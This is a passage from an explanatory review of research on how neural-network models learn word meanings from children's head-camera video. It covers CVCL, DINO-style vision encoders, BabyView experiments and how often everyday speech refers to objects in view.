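Coincidence may not be the whole explanation. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* notes that CLIP, which was not trained on Sam's recordings, also did poorly on "hand" and "floor", so some of the test frames for these words are probably hard. But CLIP did clearly better than CVCL on "kitchen", "toy" and "basket", which suggests that those words can be learned from richer data.

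Another cause is how much the members of a category differ in appearance. Cars look much alike, and Sam's crib was always the same crib, but toys can look like almost anything. Vong and colleagues measured this variation by averaging the embeddings of 100 frames from each category and checking how far individual frames lay from the average. The more a category's frames varied, the worse CVCL did on its word, with a correlation of −0.48. This correlation is moderate and based on only 22 categories, so variation in appearance can explain some of the failures but not all.

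CVCL could represent categories that include a few distinct kinds. Its single embedding for "stairs" was close to two separate groups of frames, one of wooden stairs indoors and the other of blue stairs outside. Its embedding for "puzzle" likewise covered both alphabet puzzles and animal puzzles. Some earlier psychological theories included a special mechanism for such subgroups within a concept, but CVCL formed them without one.

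The researchers also asked whether the model organised words in the same way as pictures. If pictures of cars resemble pictures of roads more than pictures of balls, the embedding for "car" should be closer to "road" than to "ball". Across all pairs of the 22 concepts, the correlation between word similarity and picture similarity was 0.37. Neither weakened model showed such a relationship. Accuracy was usually low for words, such as "hand", whose embeddings lay far from the average picture embedding for their category.

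A word can also be missing from the model's vocabulary because nobody said it often enough. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, searched CVCL's vision encoder for single units that respond to particular kinds of object. They found one for rugs, although "rug" was not in the model's vocabulary, and they could use the activity of such units to pick out the right picture. The encoder had learned to tell these objects apart from images alone. Because the researchers had to supply the names, this is evidence that the model had learned visual categories it had no words for, not that it had learned more words.

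### What Vong and colleagues concluded

Vong and colleagues present their finding as a learnability result, meaning that it shows what a given learner can learn from given data. Here, a fairly generic pair of networks learned which everyday objects some common nouns refer to. They conclude that built-in biases, knowledge of grammar and social reasoning are "not essential for making genuine progress" on learning words from one child's experience. They don't conclude that children learn words without these things, and they expect that adding some of them to the model might improve it.

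Scientific American made a broader claim, reporting that machine-learning research had shown that preprogrammed assumptions are unnecessary for picking up word meanings quickly. The researchers it interviewed were more cautious. Jessica Sullivan, who helped create the SAYCam recordings but did not help build CVCL, had believed that nobody could learn a word's meaning without some specific machinery in the mind, and said the study had changed her view for at least one case. Linda Smith called it an elegant demonstration but not sufficient evidence of what happens when a child learns. Lake pointed out that the words that were easy for CVCL are not the ones children learn fastest.

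The result is limited to a narrow part of language, since both tests used nouns for things and places that a camera can see. Eva Portelance, a computational linguist at the Mila institute in Quebec, noted that children also start learning verbs, abstract concepts and sentence structure early. Verbs would be especially hard for CVCL because it learns from still frames. A picture of a child holding a ball in the air doesn't show whether she is about to throw it or has just caught it.

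CVCL learned from transcripts, which Vong and colleagues regard as a tradeoff because transcripts gave the model ready-made word boundaries but left out emphasis and intonation. The model also went through its data many times, whereas a child experiences each moment once. The later models in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* made up to 100 passes. A hundred passes over about 1% of Sam's experience would include roughly as many utterances as he heard in the whole 19 months, but they would be the same 37,500 utterances repeated. The small size of the training set therefore understates how much practice such a model gets, though it accurately reflects how little variety there is.

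Vong and colleagues acknowledge that Sam's own actions, attention and social life implicitly supported the model's success. CVCL had no social skills, but it learned from footage that a child with such skills helped create.

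## How much depends on the visual system the model starts with

CVCL struggled with photographs of unfamiliar objects, while CLIP got nearly all of them right. CVCL may have had too few chances to connect words with objects, or its vision encoder, which had learned only from Sam's video, may have represented the objects too poorly for the model to match words to them. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing the encoder and keeping the word learning the same.

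### Training a vision encoder without labels

Most of the vision encoders in this research learned through a method called DINO or one of its later versions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO as self-distillation, because a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself.

The two copies are called the student and the teacher. From each image, the training program cuts two large crops, which typically cover more than half of the picture, and several small ones. It also blurs some crops and alters their colours. The student processes all the crops, and the teacher processes only the two large ones. Each network turns a crop into a long list of scores, which a formula converts into probabilities that add up to 1. Nobody decides in advance what the entries in the list stand for.

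The student has to give each crop the same probabilities that the teacher gives a different crop of the same image. If $P_t(x)$ is the teacher's output for a large crop $x$ and $P_s(x')$ is the student's output for another crop $x'$, the loss for the pair is

$$H = -\sum_{k} P_t(x)_k \,\log P_s(x')_k$$

where $k$ runs over the entries in the list. The program adds up this loss over every pairing of a large crop with another crop, and adjusts the student to reduce the total. Suppose a frame shows a cup on a kitchen table. A small crop may contain only the handle, while the teacher's crop contains the whole cup and half the table. The student can match the teacher only by drawing on regularities across many images, such as what handles tend to be attached to.

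The teacher doesn't learn from the loss. After each step, the program moves the teacher's values $\theta_t$ slightly towards the student's values $\theta_s$:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_s$$

The number $\lambda$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training, so the teacher is a running average of past versions of the student. Caron and colleagues found that this average outperformed the student throughout training, so the student had a better model to match.

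The two networks could also match perfectly by giving every image the same output, which would be useless. To prevent this, the program subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, so that no single entry is always the highest, and applies a low temperature to them, so that the probabilities don't all become equal. After training, researchers discard the last layers, which produce the scores, and keep the rest as the vision encoder.

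DINO needs no labels, but its designers' choice of crops and colour changes builds in the assumption that an image's embedding should stay much the same when part of the scene is missing or the light changes.

### What encoders learn from children's video

In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), Orhan, Gupta and Lake applied self-supervised learning to SAYCam soon after the recordings became available. They also assembled about 58,000 labelled frames from Sam's videos. Vong and colleagues later drew CVCL's first test from these frames.

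In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained encoders separately on each SAYCam child's video. They froze each encoder and tested it on nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places, mostly by training a simple classifier on its output. For comparison, they trained the same network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million internet photographs in 1,000 categories. DINO worked best of the three training methods they tried. On average, the encoder trained on Sam's video reached 70% of the ImageNet encoder's scores, Alice's 67% and Asa's 65%, while an untrained network reached 19%.

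An encoder trained on a random tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 varied photographs, also averaged 70%. By this measure, those photographs were about as useful for training as the roughly 3.5 million frames from Sam's recordings. The child's viewpoint seems to have made little difference, since 200 hours of video from adults' head cameras gave 66%. The same amount of short YouTube clips, which are far more varied, gave 75%.

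The encoders had learned some broad categories. When Orhan and Lake averaged the embeddings of each ImageNet category, dogs tended to lie near other dogs, and vehicles near other vehicles, even though the encoder was trained without labels. They conclude that children may be able to learn such categories without an inborn ability to pick out objects or an inborn tendency to group things by kind. But the encoders were more sensitive to backgrounds than the ImageNet encoder and worse at singling out objects. Encoders trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so Orhan and Lake suspect that a learner needs to see objects against many different backgrounds.

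DINO's training objective may add to the problem because it pulls together the embeddings of different crops from the same image. Most crops of a dog photograph contain some of the dog, but in a frame from a toddler's camera, one crop may show a cup and another the floor.

Orhan and Lake note that their results could understate what children can learn, because all the SAYCam footage totals only about 40 days of waking experience and the encoders learned from it passively. The results could also overstate it, because cropping and recolouring create many variations of a small set of images, in a way that may have no counterpart in children. The closest counterpart Orhan and Lake suggest is that the eye sees only the centre of its view sharply, which resembles cropping.

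Other training methods can give quite different results on the same footage. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025) compared encoders trained on Sam's recordings by fitting a simple classifier to each. On labelled frames from his videos, DINO reached 73% and a method that reconstructs hidden parts of a video reached 59%. On videos of toys from 12 categories, DINO reached 81% and the video method 33%. Learning from video therefore doesn't automatically produce better object categories, though it may help with other things. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (Orhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained video models on SAYCam because still frames omit the changes over time that define an action.

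In *The BabyView dataset*, Long and colleagues used DINOv2, a later version of the method, to test whether BabyView's sharper and wider pictures help. They measured recognition on ImageNet, the error in estimating depth, and how well the encoder's output could be used to label each part of a picture.

| Images used to train the encoder | ImageNet accuracy (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) | Labelling parts of a picture (higher is better) |
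|---|---|---|---|
| None (random values) | 1.4% | 0.886 | 0.5 |
| SAYCam | 52.5% | 0.518 | 21.1 |
| BabyView, 430 hours | 52.2% | 0.526 | 22.0 |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 868 hours | 53.3% | 0.505 | 22.8 |
| Ego4D (adults' head cameras) | 54.4% | 0.525 | 23.8 |
| ImageNet | 77.6% | 0.456 | 34.7 |
| A larger curated image collection | 84.5% | 0.307 | 44.5 |

The better camera made almost no difference. Ego4D, which is much larger and more varied, helped only slightly, so the difficulty isn't specific to children's recordings. Long and colleagues estimated that DINOv2 would need more than 10 million hours of footage (over 2,500 years at 4,000 waking hours a year) to match human accuracy on ImageNet, based on extending the trend from smaller to larger amounts of footage.

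This estimate extrapolates about four orders of magnitude beyond the data, so it is best read as a sign that more footage alone won't be enough for this method. The target is also too high for a toddler, who couldn't sort pictures into all of ImageNet's categories. A child learning "cup" needs far fewer distinctions, and these benchmarks don't show whether the encoders provide them.

### The same word learner with six encoders

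Frank and colleagues tested this directly with 2,441 hours of BabyView recordings from 48 children and a model much like CVCL, with the same contrastive objective. They froze the vision encoder and trained only the word embeddings and a single alignment layer between the encoder and the words.

To handle cluttered scenes, the researchers also divided the encoder's output for each frame into a grid of 16 regions, and the model compared each utterance with the region that matched it best. Training could then link an utterance about a cup to the part of the frame showing the cup, without also linking it to the rest of the kitchen. The gains were modest and appeared only for some encoders and amounts of data.

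Frank and colleagues ran this model with six encoders, all based on DINOv3, the most recent version of the method. Three were off-the-shelf encoders, already trained on about 1.7 billion curated internet images, with 22 million, 86 million and 304 million adjustable values. The researchers trained three more of the same sizes from scratch on 9.7 million BabyView frames.

The main test was again a four-way choice between photographs on white backgrounds, this time with 60 common objects. Frank and colleagues trained separate models on amounts of data from 3,000 pairs of frames and utterances up to the full 1.69 million, and fitted a curve to the scores for each encoder:

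$$\text{accuracy}(N) = 25 + \frac{A-25}{1+\exp\left(-(\log_{10}N-m)/s\right)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training pairs, and accuracy is in per cent, starting from the 25% expected from guessing. $A$ is the accuracy at which the curve flattens out, $m$ is the point on the logarithmic scale where accuracy is halfway between 25% and $A$, and $s$ describes how gradually accuracy rises.

With the largest off-the-shelf encoder and all the data, the model chose correctly 81.6% of the time, which means it identified about three quarters of the objects if it guessed on the rest. With the encoders trained on BabyView, the model scored clearly above chance when it had plenty of training pairs, but far lower than with the off-the-shelf encoders at every amount of data.

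That contrast is better evidence about the role of vision than a comparison with CVCL's 34.7% on a similar test, because Frank and colleagues had about 45 times as many utterances. They also used photographs of 117 other kinds of object from the same collection to choose the best point in each training run. This may have raised the scores a little, but they did it for all six encoders, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

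### Two checks on the gap

Without using any words from the recordings, Frank and colleagues tested whether the BabyView encoders could tell the test photographs apart. They averaged the embeddings of each category's photographs to get a prototype, then checked whether each photograph was closer to its own category's prototype than to three others. All six encoders did this almost perfectly. The check was lenient, since each photograph counted towards its own category's average, but it suggests that the BabyView encoders could distinguish spoons from buttons in clear pictures.

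The off-the-shelf encoders might still have had an advantage on the photographs, because they had learned from very similar internet images. So Frank and colleagues built a second test from the mostly non-English BabyView videos they had left out of the word training. It had 603 frames covering 82 categories, and in each trial only one of the four frames showed the named object. The off-the-shelf encoders still did clearly better.

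The BabyView encoders should have had a considerable advantage here. Frank and colleagues trained them on frames from the whole collection, whatever the language, so their training images included frames from the same videos as the test frames. On these frames, too, the off-the-shelf encoders were only modestly better at matching pictures to prototypes, but the difference was large when the model had to learn the words from everyday speech.

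A likely reason is that the prototype check uses a correct label for every picture, whereas speech provides correct labels only some of the time. Suppose a mother says "spoon" while her son looks at a messy table. If the encoder gives spoons similar embeddings wherever they appear, a few moments when the word matches what he sees can outweigh many misleading ones. An encoder whose embeddings mostly reflect the table and the light would lead the model to associate the word with those instead. Both encoders might sort clean pictures of spoons correctly, but only the first would let the model learn the word from recordings like this.

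The 81.6% result therefore shows that a learner that already has excellent vision can learn to link words to objects, not that child-scale data alone is enough. At one image per second, a child awake for 4,000 hours a year would need about 118 years to see 1.7 billion images. Many of those images also reflect human choices, since photographers tend to point cameras at things worth naming and center them in the picture.

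### How objects look from a child's height

The footage helps explain why the encoders had trouble. Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, ran object-detection software on more than 3 million frames from 31 BabyView children. A few kinds of object, such as cups and chairs, made up much of what the children saw, while most kinds appeared rarely. Objects were often partly hidden, surrounded by clutter or seen from odd angles. Many kinds, especially animals, appeared mostly as depictions, so a child may know giraffes almost entirely from things like picture books.

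*Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects in a large corpus* (2025), an earlier report on the same project, includes a hand check of the software on 100 frames. About 71% of its detections were right, and it found about 81% of the objects. It is accurate enough to show that chairs are common and penguins rare, but it is less reliable for the rare categories. The researchers also found that children tend to say the names of frequently seen objects earlier. This link disappeared once they accounted for how often children hear each word and how concrete it is, so frequent viewing may matter less than it first appears.

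Yang and colleagues' most surprising finding was that, despite this variation, objects in the children's views grouped more strongly into broad classes such as animals and food than the same objects did in standard photographs. This fits the broad categories that Orhan and Lake found in their encoders. Such broad grouping may be less helpful for learning names, because a child also has to tell apart objects within a class, such as an apple and a banana.

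Children may also benefit from a kind of repetition that current methods use badly. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) reports that, on average, the most common example of a category, such as one particular cup, made up 61% of an infant's views of that category during a meal. The infant sees that cup from many angles and distances, which could teach her how one object's appearance changes. DINO compares crops of a single image, so its objective doesn't connect a front view of the cup with a view of it from above a moment later.

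*Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) argues that where toddlers look can also help self-supervised models learn about objects. An encoder that processes the whole frame from a head camera doesn't prioritize the cup in the child's hand over the curtains behind it.

### Where good vision might come from

Children may learn good visual categories before they learn words, learn them along with words, or partly inherit them, and all three can be true to some degree.

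Brain scans now provide direct evidence that some categories come before words. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of awake infants as they looked at pictures from 12 categories, and had usable data from 101 two-month-olds. In the part of the brain that adults use to recognise things, pictures from the same category produced similar patterns of activity. This held after the researchers accounted for size, colour and two measures of shape. The division between animate and inanimate things was weak at two months, with a correlation of 0.20 between the brain patterns and an ideal division. The correlation was 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

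That leaves several months for visual categories to develop before most children show much understanding of words. It doesn't show whether the categories are inherited or learned, because a two-month-old has already had two months of visual experience. O'Doherty and colleagues found that the infants' brain patterns resembled those in a deep neural network, and they conclude that a learner can acquire such features from the statistics of visual input. The infants may have learned them this way, or they may have inherited some of them. They also saw prepared pictures in the scanner, so we can't tell from the results how well a two-month-old can find a cup on a crowded table.

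These models provide less evidence that words improve vision. CVCL did no better when it learned vision and words together than when it learned vision first. But its objective matches whole frames with whole utterances, so it gives the model only a crude signal about which part of a frame a word refers to. Long and colleagues suggest that joint learning may need methods that connect individual words with what is in view.

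Evolution can't have prepared children for buttons and spoons specifically, but it could have given them a way of dividing the world into objects, which would make buttons and spoons easier to learn. This is close to Markman's whole-object assumption, except that it would be part of vision rather than a rule about words.

### Learning to predict motion

A model can learn much more from the same footage with a different training method. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 868 hours of BabyView to predict how a scene changes over a fraction of a second. "Zero-shot" means that the model then performs tasks without any examples or further training for them.

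In training, the network receives two frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. It gets the whole first frame, $f_1$, but only 10% of the small square patches that make up the second, $f_2$. It has to produce the complete second frame, $\hat{f}_2$, and training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the real frame:

$$\hat{f}_2 = \Psi(f_1, f_2^{\text{masked}}), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert f_2 - \hat{f}_2 \rVert^2$$

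The visible patches are too few to show what things look like, so the network has to take their appearance from the first frame. It uses the patches to work out what has moved. If a hand is pushing a cup, a patch from the cup's rim may be enough to locate the rest of the cup. Appearance and motion thus become largely separate in the model, though nobody programmed it that way.

Aw and colleagues then use the trained network to run hypothetical experiments. To find the edges of the cup, they move one patch of it and have the network predict the resulting frame. In the predicted frame, the rest of the cup has moved too, while the table has stayed put. Comparing this frame with a prediction in which nothing moved shows which pixels belong to the cup.

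Other abilities build on the same method. The researchers track points by comparing predictions, estimate which of two points is farther away by tracking them between a left-eye and right-eye view, and combine motion with object outlines to test simple physical reasoning.

The model trained on BabyView judged relative depth correctly more than 90% of the time. It tracked motion about as well as some systems trained with motion labels, and it outlined objects about as well as several supervised systems, though not as well as the best one. It was nearly perfect on most short physical predictions, such as what happens to an object when a hand moves its support. V-JEPA2, another video model, did well on these predictions when trained on its usual data but not when trained on BabyView.

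Training on far more varied internet video improved Aw and colleagues' model only a little. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well as the full BabyView version on most tasks, and so did a version that saw that child's recordings only once, in order of age.

However, the result depends heavily on how the network is tested. When Aw and colleagues instead compared its embeddings directly, as they did for rival models, it beat DINOv3 on motion and depth but did worse on outlining objects. A version trained with equal shares of both frames hidden did much worse overall, even with the same total amount of visible information. Hiding unequal shares during training makes the hypothetical experiments work, and those experiments reveal knowledge that a simple comparison of embeddings would not.

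Aw and colleagues call their position architectural nativism. On this view, the network's design, its learning method and the programs that query it are inborn, while all its knowledge of particular scenes comes from experience. They see their results as a challenge to theories that infants are born with extensive knowledge of objects. A nativist could reply that the instruction "move one part and see what moves with it" already contains much of the concept of an object. A person wrote the programs with objects in mind, although they include no information about what particular objects, such as cups, look like. The researchers leave open whether a child could learn such programs.

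It is less clear whether this narrows the gap that Frank and colleagues found, though brain data offer one encouraging sign. Aw and colleagues measured how well each model's internal activity predicted brain responses to pictures in people and macaques. In the higher visual areas, training on BabyView instead of the usual data reduced V-JEPA2's score by 10.4% but their own model's by only about 2%.

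But they did not test whether the model can learn words, and they say it does not address named categories. A model could outline a plastic beaker and a china mug without recognising that both are cups. Outlines alone may not help much, judging by *Objects Before Words*. Its model's built-in grouping of the picture into objects helped most with things that are often small or partly hidden, such as feet and baskets, but raised the score on photographs of unfamiliar objects only from 34.3% to 35.4%. Aw and colleagues hope to combine their model with the language children hear, which would show whether being able to find an object makes its name easier to learn.

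## How often speech refers to something in view

Even a model that could identify every object in a frame couldn't learn much from the accompanying words if the speaker was talking about something else. Referential alignment is the degree to which an utterance refers to something visible at that moment. Researchers have estimated it by asking adults to guess words from silent video, and more recently by using software to compare transcripts with frames.

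### Guessing a muted word

Adults already have the concepts behind words such as "ball" and "think". If they can't work out from a scene which word a parent used, the scene must lack the information. Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998) based a series of experiments on this idea in *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*. They filmed four mothers playing at home with children aged 18 to 24 months, and chose the 24 nouns and 24 verbs that the mothers used most. They showed muted clips to 84 students, with a beep wherever the mother had said the word. The students knew whether the word was a noun or a verb, and they guessed after each of six beeps before giving a final answer.

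The final answers were right for 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. Nobody ever guessed eight of the 24 verbs, including "know" and "think". Seeing more uses of a word helped on average, but the most common final answer was still wrong for 18 of the verbs. As students saw more uses, more of them settled on vague words such as "look" and "toy", which fit almost any scene of a mother and child playing.

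Other students rated how easily each word brought an image to mind. Leaving aside "thing" and "hammer", every noun scored higher than every verb. Gillette and colleagues concluded that students found the verbs hard because the verbs mothers often use tend to name things a viewer can't see, and not simply because they were verbs.

The task was easier than real life in one way, because the researchers left out moments when the mother was talking about something off camera. In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina and colleagues used a random sample of everyday moments, and viewers did much worse. Only 7% of the clips were clear to most viewers, and in 90% fewer than a third of viewers guessed the word, leaving few borderline cases. Even for the names of concrete objects, there were about five unclear clips for every clear one. Twelve children aged three to five took a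 shorter version of the test and also did better on the clips that adults found clear (53% correct) than on the others (22%).

Clear clips also helped more when they came early. In a later experiment, Medina and colleagues showed viewers one clear clip and four unclear ones for each word. Viewers who saw the clear clip first named the right word at the end 37% of the time. Those who saw the same five clips with the clear one third or last did significantly worse, and viewers who saw only unclear clips didn't improve. This suggests that most of the information about a word's meaning comes from a few clear moments.

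### The child's view and the onlooker's

All these clips showed the family as an onlooker would see it. But the one toy a toddler is holding often fills her view, while her mother can see all the toys. Yurovsky, Smith and Yu (2013), in *Statistical word learning at scale*, tested whether this difference matters. They filmed four mothers and their two-year-olds playing with 25 toys, using one camera on a tripod and another on the child's forehead. They then cut a silent clip of about five seconds around each moment a toy was named, for a total of 196 clips from each camera.

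Students identified the toy in individual clips 58% of the time, whether the clips showed the child's view or came from the other camera. They knew that the word named a toy and could describe the toy loosely, which helps explain why they did so much better than viewers of everyday clips. Many clips from both cameras were either very easy or very hard.

The two views gave different results when students had to combine several unclear clips. Yurovsky and colleagues took 20 of these clips, four for each of five toys, and gave each toy a made-up name. Students who saw the view from the tripod guessed right 10% of the time on the first clip and 15% on the fourth, which was not a reliable improvement. Students who saw the view from the child's forehead went from 12% to 26%.

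The students who saw the child's view also did better after a wrong guess than on their first guess, by a margin that was just statistically reliable. A learner who remembers only one guess, as in Gleitman and Trueswell's propose-but-verify account, would have to start over after a wrong one. These students seem to have kept some record of other possibilities. The experiment was small, with five toys and four children, but it suggests that people failed to learn from unclear clips in earlier work partly because of where the camera was placed. It shows only that unclear moments are easier to combine when seen from the child's view, and doesn't show that any one moment is less ambiguous from there.

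Adults' guesses from head-camera video don't show what the child was looking at. Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured this directly in *The infant's view redefines the problem of referential uncertainty* (2021), using eye trackers worn by 36 infants who were about 19 months old on average. The infants played with their parents among 24 toys, and the parents named toys 1,508 times. In 65% of these naming events, the infant either looked at the named toy for the whole three seconds after the parent began to name it or didn't look at it at all, and the two outcomes were about equally common. When infants didn't look at the named toy, they usually spent most of the time looking at one other toy.

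An infant at play more often has one candidate meaning in front of her than the countless ones Quine's stranger faces, and that candidate is about as likely to be wrong as right. This was true both of toys that parents named often and of those they named rarely. Yu and colleagues conclude that the puzzle is less how a child narrows down a crowded scene than which moments she learns from. The pairs used to train a model like CVCL pose a similar problem, since many of them don't match.

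### Measuring alignment by machine

The toy experiments begin with moments when a parent named something within reach. Most talk in a home isn't like that, and people can't label hundreds of hours of it by hand. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead applied OpenAI's CLIP to BabyView recordings with 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children. For each utterance, they calculated the cosine similarity between its words and every frame recorded while it was spoken, and kept the highest value.

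To test these scores, Tan and colleagues gave 80 people a matching task based on 732 of the pairs. Some saw an utterance and chose among four frames, and others saw a frame and chose among four utterances. People did better on pairs with higher scores, and the fitted curve reached 50% correct at a score of about 0.25. The researchers counted an utterance as highly aligned if it scored at least 0.24, a threshold from earlier work.

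On average, 12.64% of utterances met that standard. The share was closer to 16% in some families and 8% in others, so children may differ by a factor of two in how often the talk around them matches what they see. Alignment was higher in adults' speech than in children's, in longer utterances than in short ones, and in utterances with concrete words. It fell with age only in the longer utterances, although the researchers had expected a broader decline as children grew and adults talked more about absent things.

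Many of the unaligned utterances were ordinary family talk, such as a promise that the child would see cows in Ohio, or adults talking to each other. CLIP sometimes makes mistakes. It gave "Should I get you a fork?" a fairly high score in a kitchen with no fork in view, because forks belong in kitchens. It also ignores the edges of the picture, so it can miss things there, such as the page of a book.

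Frank and colleagues had Google's Gemini rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly each utterance in their BabyView data referred to a concrete object visible in its frame. About 10% of the 1.69 million utterance-frame pairs scored 50 or more. In 7%, the speaker named the object, and most of the others contained a phrase like "look at that!". Two people who checked 1,500 frames agreed with 88% of the pairs Gemini had marked as aligned, and Gemini had also marked 84% of the pairs they considered aligned. From this check, the researchers estimated the true rate of aligned pairs at about 16%.

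These estimates are close to one another and not far from the 7% of clips that were clear in the guessing experiment. That 7% is only loosely comparable, because a viewer may fail to guess "spoon" even when a spoon is in plain view. But by every method, the useful share of everyday talk is well below a quarter.

A different kind of score describes a whole dataset. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, a project led by researchers at Meta, compared the true pairs in a dataset with the same images and utterances after random shuffling. They calculated the cosine similarity of every pair in both versions and measured how far the two sets of similarities differed. Let $P(x)$ be the share of true pairs with similarity $x$, let $Q(x)$ be the share of shuffled pairs with that similarity, and let $M(x)$ be the average of the two. The alignment score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between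 $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathcal{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

The score is 0 if true pairs look exactly like shuffled ones, and 1 if the two sets of similarities don't overlap at all. When the similarities were computed with CLIP, BabyView scored 0.012, instructional videos from the internet scored 0.193, and a set of captioned photographs scored 0.916.

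Lin and colleagues describe footage like BabyView as close to random, which is true of the dataset as a whole, but a dataset with a low alignment score can still contain a useful minority of matching pairs. Suppose that a tenth of the true pairs had a high similarity, and that all the other true pairs and every shuffled pair had a low one. Then $P$ would be 0.1 for "high" and 0.9 for "low", $Q$ would be 0 for "high" and 1 for "low", and the alignment score would be only 0.05. A learner that could find that tenth would have good examples. BabyView's score is even lower, at 0.012, which suggests that CLIP, having learned from tidier pictures, doesn't clearly distinguish the aligned moments from the rest. A newer model that can process video gave BabyView a score of 0.059.

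### Training on more and less aligned data

Lin and colleagues then tested whether alignment affects learning. They trained models on four datasets, each with between 407,000 and 483,000 image-text pairs. Each model's vision and language parts had also learned only from that kind of data. They used both a contrastive model, broadly like CVCL but with a more complex language encoder, and a generative model, which learns to produce the words that go with an image.

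They also built a new test, Machine-DevBench. The model gets a word or sentence and has to choose between two pictures, so guessing scores 50%. The test has more than 3,700 trials, and an image generator made the pictures. All the words occur in all four training sets, so no model is marked down for words missing from its training data. In noun trials, the wrong picture comes from the same broad category as the right one, such as a cat for "dog", so a model can't succeed just by telling animals from furniture. Half of the overall score comes from nouns and adjectives, and half from eight kinds of sentence.

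| Training data | Alignment score (CLIP) | Contrastive model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Ego4D (adults' head cameras) | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models trained on BabyView scored barely above chance. The contrastive model scored only 52.0% on nouns alone, so the difficult sentences don't explain the low scores. Well-aligned data helped most with common words, so more examples of a word did little to make up for poor alignment.

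These four datasets differ in much more than alignment. Captioned photographs are sharper and better framed than a toddler's video, and the captions average ten words, while utterances in BabyView average five. To isolate the effect of alignment, Lin and colleagues kept the photographs and captions but gave a growing share of the photographs the wrong caption.

| Photographs with the wrong caption | Contrastive model | Contrastive model, nouns only | Generative model |
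|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 77.5% | 61.9% |
| 25% | 65.9% | 76.8% | 57.7% |
| 50% | 64.6% | 76.1% | 55.3% |
| 75% | 61.2% | 71.5% | 50.9% |
| All | 48.8% | 49.4% | 49.4% |

The researchers take this as confirmation that alignment is the causal factor. The result does show that a model needs some true pairs, since both designs fell to chance without any. But even with three in four captions wrong, the contrastive model got 71.5% of the nouns right, keeping about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Sparse alignment alone therefore doesn't explain why the same design learned almost nothing from BabyView.

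How well a learner copes with irrelevant talk depends partly on how it learns. The generative model was far less tolerant of wrong captions than the contrastive model, and had fallen to about chance by 75%. A likely reason is that it has to predict every word of a caption, even a wrong one, while a contrastive model only has to rank the true caption above others.

Even with 75% of their captions shuffled, the photographs kept several advantages over BabyView, including more correct captions. About 121,000 of the 483,000 photographs still had the right caption, whereas BabyView's 468,000 pairs would include about 47,000 aligned ones at a rate of 10%, or 75,000 at 16%. Lin and colleagues didn't test any shuffling level between 75% and 100%, so the contrastive model might have done much worse with only a tenth of the captions correct.

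The wrong captions were also random. A picture of a train might get a caption about a giraffe, and over many pairs such errors cancel out. At home, mismatches between speech and sight are more regular. People talk about forks in kitchens whether or not a fork is in view, and CVCL linked "hand" to sand because the two often occurred together. Such regular errors can lead a model to learn the wrong meaning for a word.

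The shuffled models also kept a vision encoder trained on millions of well-composed photographs, which matters a great deal for learning words. With an off-the-shelf encoder at least as strong, Frank and colleagues reached 81.6% on their own four-way choice test using BabyView speech, most of it unaligned. A model can evidently learn words from sparsely aligned speech if its vision is good enough, but it seems to struggle when both vision and alignment are poor.

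The words also didn't improve the models' vision. Lin and colleagues tested the BabyView encoder on ImageNet photographs with a simple classifier, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% before the contrastive training to 47.5% afterwards. When the training used captioned photographs, accuracy hardly changed, even if every caption was wrong, so misaligned language can't fully explain that loss either.

### Keeping only the useful pairs

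Frank and colleagues ran the reverse experiment on real family talk. They trained their best model on only the roughly 172,000 pairs that Gemini had rated as aligned, about a tenth of the data. It scored 88.8%, compared with 81.6% for the same model trained on all 1.69 million pairs. The weaker encoders trained on BabyView also did better with the aligned pairs alone.

They also trained on everything except the aligned pairs, which left about 1.5 million pairs, and accuracy dropped sharply. To test whether the aligned pairs had helped only because they contained more of the tested nouns or had a convenient length, the researchers instead removed an equally large set of unaligned pairs with similar nouns and lengths. Accuracy rose slightly. The aligned pairs were valuable because the named thing was visible.

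This fits Vong and colleagues' finding that one direct label was worth at least seven natural examples. It also supports Gleitman and Trueswell's view that learners depend on a few clear moments.

The 88.8% is hard to compare with anything a child does because Gemini helped select the pairs, and Gemini can already recognize a cup and connect it to the word "cup", which the learner still has to learn to do. Gemini also gave the highest ratings to objects that were prominent and central in the frame, so the selected pairs probably had clearer pictures as well as more relevant words. The result is best read as an estimate of what a learner could gain from perfect or near-perfect selection. The other nine tenths of the pairs are also useful, since models trained on all the pairs came closer to people's judgments of how closely nouns are related than models trained on the aligned pairs alone.

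### How a learner might find the useful moments

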